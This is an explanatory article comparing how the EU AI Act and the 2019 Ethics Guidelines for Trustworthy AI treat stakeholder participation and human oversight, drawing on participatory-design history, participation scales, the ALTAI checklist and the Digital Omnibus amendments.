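# Stakeholder involvement and human oversight in the EU AI Act and the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

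## Participation, oversight and the two EU texts

Stakeholder involvement and human oversight are two principles of European Union policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Stakeholder involvement means any contact with the users of a system, the people it affects, or their representatives, from notifying them to making decisions with them. Human oversight means a person's ability to monitor an AI system, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Both principles appear in the non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019) and in the AI Act (2024), which is law. People who want affected groups to take part in designing AI often cite the two texts, but it is less clear whether the texts require anyone to include those groups.

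### Origins in the trade unions

Participatory design means designing a technology with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and giving them a real say in the decisions. It grew out of projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, though accounts differ on the date. Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere* traces it to 1970 and to four metal factories in Norway and Sweden, where computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers studied the effects of automation. *Designing Democracy*, a history of the later UTOPIA project, describes the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's work with his country's Iron and Metal Workers' Union in the early 1970s. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) puts the start in the late 1970s. The unions feared that computers, which were moving from routine tasks into skilled work, would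 replace their members or make their jobs less skilled.

In the 1970s researchers mostly helped local unions influence technology that employers were introducing. In UTOPIA, a project the Nordic graphic workers' unions started in 1981, researchers set out to design new technology. *Co-operative Design* (Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, 2000), written by people who had worked on the project, describes how five union members joined researchers from Stockholm and Aarhus to work on newspaper page make-up and image processing. Graphic workstations were only just emerging, so the group made mock-ups with wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and colour slides arranged in sequence along the walls. The graphic workers learned what they wanted from a real machine by doing their normal work on these mock-ups. The group then turned what they had learned into requirements for a system that a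 Swedish manufacturer was developing. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* piloted the image system in real production.

Bødker and colleagues consider the method, more than the pilot, their main result. They acknowledge that production did not change in the early 1980s, because managers opposed the union's ideas about work and the union opposed the managers' technology. By 2000, they write, early user involvement had become a standard "to which most developers pay at least lip service". The gap between endorsing user involvement and practising it is therefore much older than AI ethics.

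### What sets it apart

User testing is easily confused with participatory design. In a user test, users show where an existing design fails. They can report that a button is hard to find, but they usually can't say that the whole system should do a different job. In the 1990s Bødker and colleagues worked with the first three Danish companies to set up usability laboratories. They attributed the weakness of such laboratories to a lack of cooperation between designers, testers and users, and to evaluations that came after the design was made and had little effect on it.

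Consultation can come earlier, before the design is fixed. But the organisation running it still makes the decision, and may ignore every opinion it gets.

Human oversight concerns a system in operation, and the person who exercises it typically works for the organisation that uses the system. For example, a bank employee may be able to overrule a credit score. The loan applicant has no part in this, and the employee may have had no part in the design. Conversely, nurses could help to design a triage system from the first sketch, and the hospital could then run it with nobody able to stop it. Participation and oversight can support each other (the nurses might insist on a way to override the system), but evidence that an organisation practises one is not evidence that it practises the other.

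### The ladder and the spectrum

Since "involvement" covers so much, anyone who wants to judge a claim of involvement needs a scale. The best-known one comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, defined participation as a redistribution of power to people who lack it, and ranked eight kinds by how much power citizens get:

- **Nonparticipation:** (1) manipulation and (2) therapy, where officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants.
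- **Tokenism:** (3) informing, (4) consultation and (5) placation. Citizens hear, speak and even advise, while officials keep the right to decide.
- **Citizen power:** (6) partnership, (7) delegated power and (8) citizen control. Citizens negotiate with officials, then hold most of the seats, then run the programme.

In one of Arnstein's cases, officials in New Haven, Connecticut, called a meeting about their application for a federal grant under the Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods. Residents demanded to know why they had had no part in writing it. The director replied that it was only a proposal to get planning funds, and that residents would be deeply involved once the money came. He also told the 300 people present that the meeting was itself an example of participation, and had them vote by show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared the vote to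 asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, by contrast, consultation changed the plan. Planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Both cases fall on the same rung of Arnstein's ladder, which shows how rough the ladder is. Arnstein acknowledged this, noting that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group.

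The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) has a gentler scale, with five levels of increasing public influence. IAP2 (2018) gives each level a goal and a promise from the organiser to the public. The table gives a shortened version of the promise and an AI example for each level.

| Level | Promise to the public | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | We will keep you informed. | A company tells customers that they are chatting with a machine. |
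| Consult | We will listen, and tell you how your input influenced the decision. | An employer asks staff for their views on a planned AI system that will process their data. |
| Involve | We will work with you so that the options directly reflect your concerns. | People from several professions develop ideas for health-care AI in joint workshops. |
| Collaborate | We will build your advice into the decision as far as possible. | Researchers and journalists co-design a language model that journalists control. |
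| Empower | We will implement what you decide. | A newsroom's staff vote on whether to adopt an AI tool, and the publisher obeys the vote. |

The health-care workshops and the journalists' model are real projects that Elmqvist and colleagues describe. The newsroom vote is invented, because real cases at the top level are hard to find. The nearest one in their survey is a project in which contributors without formal training helped to build machine translation for more than 30 African languages, though helping to build a system is not quite the same as having the final word on it. The consultation example has a legal basis in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under the regulation, an organisation that assesses the risks of processing personal data must seek the views of the people concerned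 or their representatives, but only "where appropriate".

The two scales disagree about the lower levels. For Arnstein, informing and consulting can be legitimate first steps, but they are a sham if nothing follows. IAP2 treats every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, the time, the resources and how much people care about the decision. On that view, a company that promises only to inform, and does so, has done nothing wrong; it would be at fault if it promised more than it delivered. This view has some merit, since some bodies have no power to offer the highest levels. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* warns that public agencies generally may not hand over their authority to decide. However, the same agency does not count informing as engagement at all, and IAP2 may be moving toward that position. IAP2 (2026) surveyed practitioners on a revised spectrum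 until June 2026. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a post by a consultant who took part in the work, the version sent to IAP2's international body in late July no longer includes informing as a level of participation, on the ground that one-way communication gives nobody any influence. That version was still awaiting adoption at that point.

The choice of scale affects how one reads EU law. A duty to tell people that a machine is assessing them counts as stakeholder involvement in the broad sense, but it falls far short of participatory design.

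### The Guidelines and the Act

The High-Level Expert Group on AI appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Guidelines on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines are non-binding advice, so a company cannot be fined for ignoring them.

Unlike the 2019 Ethics Guidelines, the AI Act is a law. It is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, an act of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 13 June 2024 as the Act's date of signature. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it.

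Only part of the Act's text is legally binding. An EU law opens with numbered recitals, which explain the reasons for the rules, and continues with articles, which are the rules. A recital creates no duty by itself. Ullstein and colleagues add that a recital can be a compromise, a non-binding sentence that may remain where negotiators could not agree on a binding rule. Authorities and courts do read the articles in light of the recitals, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, explains. A judge may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to replace a missing one. This is a problem for anyone who cites the Act in support of participatory design, because most of its language on the subject is in the recitals.

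The Act's articles place duties mainly on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use those systems in their own work. If a software firm sells a program that sorts job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer. The job applicant is neither, and the Act treats the applicant as someone to protect.

How much a provider or deployer must do depends on the risk. The Act bans a few practices outright and barely regulates most AI systems. Its heavy duties, including human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Under Annex I, it can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers,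 such as a surgical robot.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. The EU then moved the dates that matter most here, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The main steps now run as follows, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

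- **2 February 2025:** the first bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff.
- **2 August 2025:** rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.
- **2 August 2026:** transparency rules. Authorities can now enforce these, along with the bans and the rules on general-purpose models and AI literacy.
- **2 December 2026:** new bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material.
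- **2 December 2027:** rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I.

Before the amendment, the last two dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delay is sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve months for the products. According to a recital, the dates were moved because the technical standards providers would use to comply and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late.

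The postponement also means that some systems will never have to meet the high-risk rules. If a firm puts a CV-sorting system on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the rules will not apply to it unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case the provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The European Union also softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Machinery was also moved out of the Act's direct scope, and the Commission is to write matching requirements into EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

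As of December 2026, then, nobody has yet had to comply with the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Enforced rule or funding signal

Testing whether the principles of stakeholder involvement and human oversight bind anyone, or serve mainly to win research funding, requires two definitions. Without them, the answers are mostly opinions.

A principle is *enforced* if someone is required to act on it, someone else checks whether they did, and they face consequences if they did not. The requirement can come from a law or from a contract, such as a grant agreement. A questionnaire that a company fills in about itself does not count as a check. The consequence might be a fine, an order to take a system off the market, or the loss of a grant.

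A principle is a *funding signal* if stating it helps to win money and nobody later checks whether the project followed it. The New Haven proposal may be an example. The director promised future involvement to get the grant, and his promise was a funding signal if the federal funder never followed up on it.

Each definition has a weakness. A rule is enforceable if it has a duty, a checker and a penalty on paper, but it is hard to call it enforced if no authority has ever used them. The funding signal depends partly on a lack of published checks, which is weaker evidence than it seems because a funding officer may have looked into a project's promises without leaving any public trace. What funders ask for in their reporting forms and what their reviewers write would be better evidence.

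A principle such as human oversight can be an enforced rule in one setting and a funding signal in another. From December 2027 a firm that sells a new CV-sorting system must design it so that people can oversee it. An authority can inspect the system, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A university team can also promise human oversight in a grant application for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so nobody will check that promise unless the funder does. We could therefore learn little about human oversight in one setting from evidence about the other.

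A principle can also be neither a funding signal nor an enforced rule. This happens when a funder rewards a promise of stakeholder involvement and later checks whether it was kept, but the project faces no consequences for breaking it. It also happens when a company lists stakeholder involvement among the values on its website, with no grant at stake and no legal article requiring it.

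## What the 2019 Guidelines ask for

The Guidelines have 41 pages and three chapters, which become more practical as they go on, so what counts as following them depends on the chapter. Ó Fathaigh (2019) outlines the chapters in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Chapter I names four ethical principles grounded in fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a result). Chapter II turns these principles into seven requirements, and Chapter III turns those into questions for developers and deployers.

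The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that carries the full text, lists the requirements:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure and accurate, with a fallback plan.
3. **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and controls access to it.
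4. **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with a machine and can get an explanation.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits society, including future generations.
7. **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

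Human oversight appears in all three chapters of the Guidelines, more or less unchanged. In Chapter I, under respect for human autonomy, the expert group wrote that people who interact with AI must keep control over their own lives, and that this means securing human oversight of work processes in AI systems. Chapter II makes "human agency and oversight" a requirement, and Chapter III has questions about it.

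The Guidelines are less consistent about participation. Their strongest call for it comes early, under prevention of harm, where they say that vulnerable persons should "be included in the development, deployment and use of AI systems". Read literally, this would involve benefit claimants or people with disabilities while engineers are still designing a system. But the requirements that follow from prevention of harm, which cover robustness, privacy and societal well-being, do not repeat the call. Participation reappears mainly under fairness, in weaker terms.

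### Where participation appears

In a short paragraph on stakeholder participation under the fairness requirement, the Guidelines call it "advisable" to consult, throughout a system's life cycle, the people it may directly or indirectly affect. They also call it "beneficial" to ask for regular feedback after launch and to set up longer-term ways of taking part. The only example is an organisation that informs and consults its workers and lets them participate while it introduces AI.

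The example uses terms from European labour law and suits workplaces where a union or works council can speak for the staff. In a welfare office, it would cover the caseworkers who use the system. Claimants have more to lose from a wrong decision but often have no similar body to represent them, and the expert group did not suggest how to reach them.

The requirement on human agency and oversight includes a different form of participation. The expert group wrote that where a system puts fundamental rights at risk, an assessment of that risk should come before development, and "mechanisms should be put into place to receive external feedback". The verb is firmer here, but the organisation only has to receive feedback. An address for complaints would arguably be enough, and on IAP2's spectrum that is consultation at most.

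In *Human Agency and Oversight*, Pratesi and Siebert adapted the expert group's paragraph on fundamental rights for an online reference work and added a sentence recommending participatory design as a way to bring in the perspective of affected people. The recommendation is sensible, but the original paragraph does not mention participatory design, so anyone who quotes the adaptation as if it were the Guidelines credits the expert group with a commitment it did not make there.

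Chapter II also describes methods for meeting the requirements. Some are technical, such as testing, and others are non-technical, such as codes of conduct and certification. Two of the non-technical methods concern who takes part:

- **Stakeholder participation and social dialogue.** The expert group wants an open discussion that involves the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations), other stakeholders and the general public. It observes that many organisations already have panels on which lawyers, technical experts, ethicists, consumer representatives and workers discuss the use of AI. The panels discuss, and the text gives them no power to decide.
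- **Diversity and inclusive design teams.** The expert group calls it "critical" that the teams that design, test, deploy and buy AI systems reflect the diversity of users and of society.

The Guidelines use "critical", a stronger word than any in their paragraph on stakeholder participation, about whom an organisation hires. A team that includes a former benefit claimant may well notice things that other teams miss. But that person answers to an employer, and other claimants did not choose them as a representative.

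### How much weight the verbs carry

In their detailed requirements, the 2019 Guidelines mostly use "should" for things an organisation can do by itself, such as assessing risks to rights, removing discriminatory bias from data, or making a system accessible. They describe talking to affected people in general as "advisable".

The Guidelines' advice to consult affected people is no firmer for a welfare system than for a spam filter. A reasonable defence of the softer word is that the Guidelines cover every kind of AI, and a developer can't be expected to consult everyone whose e-mail a spam filter might misplace. But the expert group could have written that developers should consult affected people when a system helps decide on welfare or jobs, just as it asked for a rights assessment only where rights are at risk.

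Summaries of the Guidelines recommend stakeholder involvement more strongly than the detailed paragraph does. The European Commission's page says AI systems should "involve relevant stakeholders throughout their entire life circle". The expert group's own list of key guidance also includes a plain instruction to involve stakeholders throughout the life cycle. On IAP2's spectrum, "involve" is one level above "consult", so a reader of the summary and a reader of the detailed paragraph could disagree about what the Guidelines recommend. The detailed paragraph is safer to rely on because summaries tend to lose qualifications. The Commission's sentence also has "AI systems" as its subject, which leaves open which person or organisation should involve the stakeholders.

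### Three forms of oversight in a welfare office

The 2019 Guidelines describe three approaches to human oversight. Suppose a city's welfare office uses an AI system to read housing benefit applications and recommend approving or rejecting each one.

- **Human-in-the-loop** is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". Here, each proposal goes to a caseworker, who can change it before the office sends a letter.
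- **Human-on-the-loop** means that people can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and can monitor how it operates. Staff can change how the system weighs income and rent while engineers are still building it. After launch, a supervisor watches the results and notices, for example, that rejections of single parents have doubled.
- **Human-in-command** is the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The head of the office might let the system approve applications but never reject them, or let caseworkers depart from its proposals.

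Human-in-command explicitly includes the decision not to use an AI system in a particular situation. The head of the welfare office could decide not to use the system for applicants with disabilities, or go back to having caseworkers read every application. This is the widest power of the three, because the other two apply only if the system will be used.

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the expert group wrote is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For example, if the office gets 40,000 applications a month and has 20 caseworkers who each work 140 hours, they have about four minutes per application. That is enough time to click "confirm", but hardly enough to check a tenancy agreement. Slower checks would make people who qualify wait longer for their rent money. The less oversight a person can exercise over a system,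 the more testing and the stricter governance the expert group asks for.

The Guidelines define human-on-the-loop as human intervention during the design cycle and monitoring once the system is running. People often use the term differently, for a supervisor who can step in during operation. A supervisor in the welfare office who sees the rejections double would fit the Guidelines' definition even if they had no way to stop the letters. The expert group mentions the ability to override a decision in its definition of human-in-command instead. An organisation that reports a human "on the loop" has therefore not shown that anyone can halt the system.

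All three definitions also concern what a human is able to do. A caseworker who could change every proposal but has never changed one still satisfies the wording of human-in-the-loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has since warned that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

None of the definitions specifies who the human is. In practice it would nearly always be an employee, but the wording of human-on-the-loop also allows a welfare office to let claimants intervene in the design cycle, in which case oversight and participation would overlap. The expert group did not draw that connection, and an office can adopt all three approaches without involving any claimants.

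### Why a requirement here binds nobody

In the Guidelines, a "requirement" is a condition that a system has to meet to deserve the label "trustworthy", much as a hotel needs certain facilities to earn a fourth star. Meeting the requirements is voluntary, and the Guidelines don't provide for anyone to inspect whether a system meets them.

The expert group was an independent adviser to the Commission with no power to legislate, so it could not create legal duties. The Guidelines state that organisations can voluntarily opt to use them. They say "must" in some places, for instance on the ability of public enforcers to exercise oversight, but it has no more legal force than "advisable".

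The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but give guidance only on the ethical and robust parts, since existing law applies anyway. Where the Guidelines overlap with a legal duty, as they do on data protection, an organisation has to comply because of the law, and the Guidelines add nothing to its liability.

The Guidelines could gain legal force in two ways. If a city wrote the seven requirements into its contract with a software supplier, the supplier would be bound by that contract to meet them. Legislators could also turn parts of the Guidelines into law. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on a Polish legal website, points out that recital 7 of the AI Act refers to the expert group's work. Recitals are not binding, however, and the Act's binding rule on the oversight of high-risk systems, Article 14, has its own wording.

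### What ALTAI asks

The list of questions in Chapter III was a trial version. After a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, the expert group presented a revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The list is intended for developers and deployers and has a section for each of the seven requirements. Inside Global Tech (2020), a legal blog, noted at the time that the list was not mandatory and that no scheme existed to certify that a company had followed it.

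Oversight gets detailed treatment. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), in which engineers apply the list to a driver-assistance system, gives the numbering: six main questions on human agency and autonomy, then five on human oversight. Pratesi and Siebert count 19 in total, presumably because they include follow-up questions. The five on oversight cover the following points:

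- whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, and which of the three oversight approaches applies to it;
- whether the people who oversee it have had specific training;
- whether the organisation can detect and respond to harmful effects on users and affected people;
- whether there is a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation;
- whether the organisation has taken special measures if the system is self-learning or autonomous.

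The welfare office could answer all of these questions from its own files, without contacting claimants, because they concern staff, training and equipment. The questions are still useful, since an office could learn from them that it lacks a stop button, for example.

The only question under "Stakeholder participation" is whether the project considered a mechanism to include the widest range of possible stakeholders in design and development. Related questions appear elsewhere in the list. The table summarizes the main ones and shows whether a project could truthfully answer "yes" to each without talking to anyone outside its team.

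| ALTAI question | Is a truthful "yes" possible without talking to anyone outside the team? |
|---|---|
| Did you consider a mechanism for including the widest range of stakeholders? | Yes. The team can consider one and decide against it. |
| Did you assess whether the team engaged with likely users or affected people? | Yes. The team can assess this and find that it did not. |
| Did you set up a process for third parties to report risks or biases? | Yes. The team can publish an e-mail address that nobody uses. |
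| Did you consult affected communities about the right definition of fairness? | No. |
| Did you involve or consult people who need assistive technology? | No, though the question sets no minimum number of people. |
| Did you inform and consult affected workers and their representatives in advance? | No, but talking to the organisation's own staff is enough. |

Answering the last three questions requires real contact with people, so ALTAI is more than a form that anyone can complete from a desk. The expert group also had people such as benefit claimants in mind. ALTAI's glossary defines a "subject" as a person whom the system affects, and one example is someone whose benefits depend on a decision that an AI system supports. However, none of the six questions covers what the people consulted said, or whether the project changed anything as a result. Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by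 how much influence people have over the outcome, but a project could score well on ALTAI with the kind of meeting that New Haven's officials held.

The wording about workers became weaker. In the 2019 list, the expert group asked whether the organisation had prepared for the system by "informing and involving" affected workers and their representatives. In ALTAI, the group changed this to "informing and consulting". The general question now refers to the widest possible range of stakeholders instead of "different" ones, but it covers design and development, and no longer use. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists what the group changed after the pilot, including a shorter set of questions, consistent wording and a clearer line between legal obligations and recommendations. "Consulting" may simply be the more familiar term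 in labour law, but it is a step below "involving" on IAP2's spectrum.

### Who fills it in

An organisation that answers "no" to every question faces no consequences. According to *How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's instructions for the web version, the tool produces recommendations and a chart of how well the organisation thinks it meets each requirement. Only the organisation can see these results, and the group's members do not guarantee that an assessed system meets the requirements. Organisations can also pick the questions they consider relevant and add others. People are more candid about weaknesses when no competitor or regulator is reading, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from telling a careful assessment from a careless one.

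The same instructions recommend that a mixed team, from inside or outside the organisation, complete the list. The suggested members are designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal or compliance officers, managers, and the front-end staff who will use the system. Affected people are not among them, although the expert group says one of ALTAI's purposes is to involve all relevant stakeholders. A welfare office that followed the advice would usefully include its caseworkers, but they and the managers would have to guess what claimants think.

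Published uses of the list are similar. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud) describes a feasibility study of a commercial system that recommends products. Three researchers and the company that supplied the case each completed the list independently. This is a good way to find out how much the result depends on the assessor, but none of the assessors was a shopper.

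*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) also reports an ALTAI self-assessment, for a tool that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Human agency and oversight got the lowest score of the seven requirements, 3.66. The team noted that dental experts make the final decision, and added a disclaimer to the software to affirm its respect for human autonomy. It concluded that five of the other requirements, including the one that contains the participation question, needed no further changes. The disclaimer may remind dentists who is responsible, but it gives them no new way to check or correct an estimate and doesn't help the person whose age is being estimated.

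Critics of ethics checklists have long warned of a "tick-box" approach, in which people believe they have met a requirement because they have answered the questions. The expert group gave the same warning in the Guidelines. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes training that is still built on ALTAI's seven requirements, and defends checklists more narrowly, as a way to help people who face a complicated project and don't know where to begin. In the training sessions, groups of up to seven people work through realistic cases and argue about which problems are serious.

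Prégent and Grinbaum's early pilots also found that participants struggled to match a concern to a requirement. Often several matches are defensible. Profiling employees' behaviour, for example, could belong under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency. ALTAI's general question about participation appears only under fairness, so a team that classifies its concerns about a welfare system under oversight, and picks its questions accordingly, may never reach it. Discussions like those Prégent and Grinbaum organise make a team less likely to miss the question. But the two designed their training for researchers, engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students, so welfare claimants would normally be absent from those discussions too.

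## What the AI Act requires on stakeholder involvement

The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to tell people certain things about AI systems, but no article requires them to consult the people a system affects. The Guidelines recommend such consultation, which the Act mentions mostly in its non-binding recitals and in one article about voluntary codes.

### Comparing the recitals with the articles

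Ullstein and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for this. They looked for participation in every recital and then checked whether the matching articles contained it. They counted contact between a provider or deployer and "end users" as participation, and defined end users as anyone who uses a system, works with it or is subject to it. On this definition, both the recruiter who operates CV-sorting software and the applicant whose CV it sorts are end users.

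The researchers searched the Act's 180 recitals for 15 words and word stems, such as "stakeholder", "affected", "vulnerable", "participat" and "consult", and found matches in 101. They read the other 79 by hand in case any described participation in different words, but none did. They kept only 12 of the 101 matches. For example, they discarded recitals that only used a phrase like "human-centric AI" or discussed protecting people from discrimination, because neither gives anyone a role.

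For each of these, two researchers separately noted who should contact whom, about what, how, when and why. They sorted the recitals into two groups:

- **Inform (eight recitals):** AI literacy, ethical principles, notice to workers, notice to other people subject to a system, the EU's public database of high-risk systems, notice that one is dealing with a machine, labels on deepfakes, and the right to an explanation.
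- **Consult or involve (five recitals):** ethical principles, risk management, fundamental rights impact assessments, tests in real-world conditions, and voluntary codes of conduct.

The recital on ethical principles is in both groups, so the groups of eight and five total twelve rather than thirteen. The researchers had planned to use finer categories, but the Act's wording was too vague. They found nothing that corresponded to "collaborate" or "empower", the two highest levels of IAP2's spectrum.

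Most of the passages on informing people in the AI Act's recitals reappear as duties in its articles, but almost all of those on consulting stakeholders are left out. Of the five recitals that suggest consultation, only the one on voluntary codes has a matching article that mentions stakeholder participation (Article 95).

After finding so little, Ullstein and colleagues went through the Act's obligations for high-risk systems and marked every passage where outsiders could supply knowledge that the company's own team lacks. They found 29 passages and grouped them into five clusters. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

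| Cluster | What the Act requires | What outsiders could add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level | Applicants describe harms that the engineers did not expect |
| Data | Use representative data and look for biases and gaps | People from a region point out who is missing from the data |
| Resilience testing | Make the system robust against errors and attacks | Outside experts try to break it |
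| Information provision | Write clear instructions and inform people who are subject to the system | Recruiters report which instructions they misread |
| Impact assessment | Assess effects on fundamental rights or data protection | Affected people help to design a complaints procedure |

They also looked for real projects that resemble these. For information provision, they chose a 2019 American project in which researchers worked with the charity 412 Food Rescue on software that matches food donations with recipients. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations went through the interface in one-hour sessions and commented on its explanations. For resilience testing, they chose a challenge in which the AI developer Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to break a model's safeguards and paid up to $15,000 for a universal method of defeating them. Ullstein and colleagues question whether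 this challenge was participation or outsourced technical labour.

### How far the study can be trusted

The study is strong evidence about what the text lacks, because the researchers covered every recital, and a recital would usually explain any duty to consult. However, they took their list of matching articles from a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, so the comparison would have missed any article omitted from that list. The second step closes this small gap for the main obligations on high-risk systems, but not for the rest of the Act.

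The figure of 29 deserves less weight because it depends on how strictly the researchers judged. Outside knowledge helps with almost any duty, so another pair might have marked ten passages or fifty. Only two of the 29, both in Article 26, already require a company to contact the people its system affects, and both require only that it inform them. The study also leaves out participation in writing standards and official codes, and it doesn't examine what companies do in practice.

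Ullstein and colleagues published their finding in October 2025, before the Digital Omnibus, but it still holds under the amended law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 4, 10, 27, 50, 60 and 95, among others, but added no duty to consult affected people. It left Articles 9, 26, 61 and 86 unchanged.

### From the Guidelines to Article 95

Two recitals connect the Act to the Guidelines. According to Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the expert group's seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles", which avoids the confusion caused by the word "requirement".

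Recital 27 is vaguer about participation than the Guidelines. The expert group advised consulting the people a system may affect, but the recital describes fairness as developing and using AI "in a way that includes diverse actors". A company could read that as advice about hiring. Ullstein and colleagues suggest that the phrase may refer to the data rules in Article 10, in which case "including" diverse people would mean collecting data about them.

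Recital 27 also says that the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct, and the article on those codes, Article 95, does mention stakeholder participation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, gives the current wording. The AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) and the member states must help companies to draw up voluntary codes. These can cover "applicable elements" of the EU's ethics guidelines, as well as inclusive design through diverse teams and "the promotion of stakeholders' participation in that process".

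Article 95 requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct, but companies do not have to adopt any of them. A code may also omit stakeholder participation, because the elements the article lists are only examples.

Article 95 is stricter than the Guidelines in one respect, because codes under its second paragraph need clear objectives and performance indicators. A trade association for recruitment software could, for example, commit its members to four design sessions a year with rejected applicants, and anyone could count the sessions. That would be a better commitment than most of the practices covered by ALTAI's questions. But the article leaves the rules on who counts the sessions, and what happens to a member that holds none, to each code.

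Stakeholder participation and human oversight both started in the 2019 Guidelines. Article 14 of the AI Act made human oversight a binding design requirement, while participation moved to another voluntary text.

### Judging risk without asking anyone

The recitals and articles differ most clearly on risk management. Recital 65 states that a provider choosing measures against the risks of a high-risk system should, "when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders". Article 9, which contains the actual risk-management duty, does not mention experts or external stakeholders.

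Article 9 sets out detailed duties, but a provider can meet them all without consulting stakeholders. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures to address them, test the system against metrics it has defined beforehand, and revise its assessment as data from real use comes in. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

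The risk that remains after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement. In practice it will be the provider, which profits from the sale, while the applicants whom a CV-sorting program might wrongly reject carry the risk. This judgement is one of the best places for a provider to start applying Recital 65, because what counts as acceptable is only partly a technical question.

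Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The provider must also look for biases and gaps in the data, but again it may do so without speaking to anyone from the groups concerned.

Providers of high-risk AI systems could already, in exceptional cases, process sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends this permission, under strict conditions, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The change may well help, because a vendor can't easily measure whether its software rejects disabled applicants more often if it doesn't know who is disabled. One condition is that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. Providers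 and deployers don't have to consider whether they could find the bias by asking disabled applicants.

### What companies must tell people

The Act's firm duties towards affected people are all duties to inform. Article 26 contains two of them.

Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, following any national procedures for informing staff. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to it. Article 26(11) sets no deadline, so the Act doesn't specify whether a bank may wait until after it has refused a loan to tell the applicant about its credit-scoring system.

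Article 50 sets transparency duties that also cover systems that aren't high-risk. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction or exposure. The Omnibus left these duties mostly in place but changed how the Commission handles the codes of practice on labelling AI-generated content.

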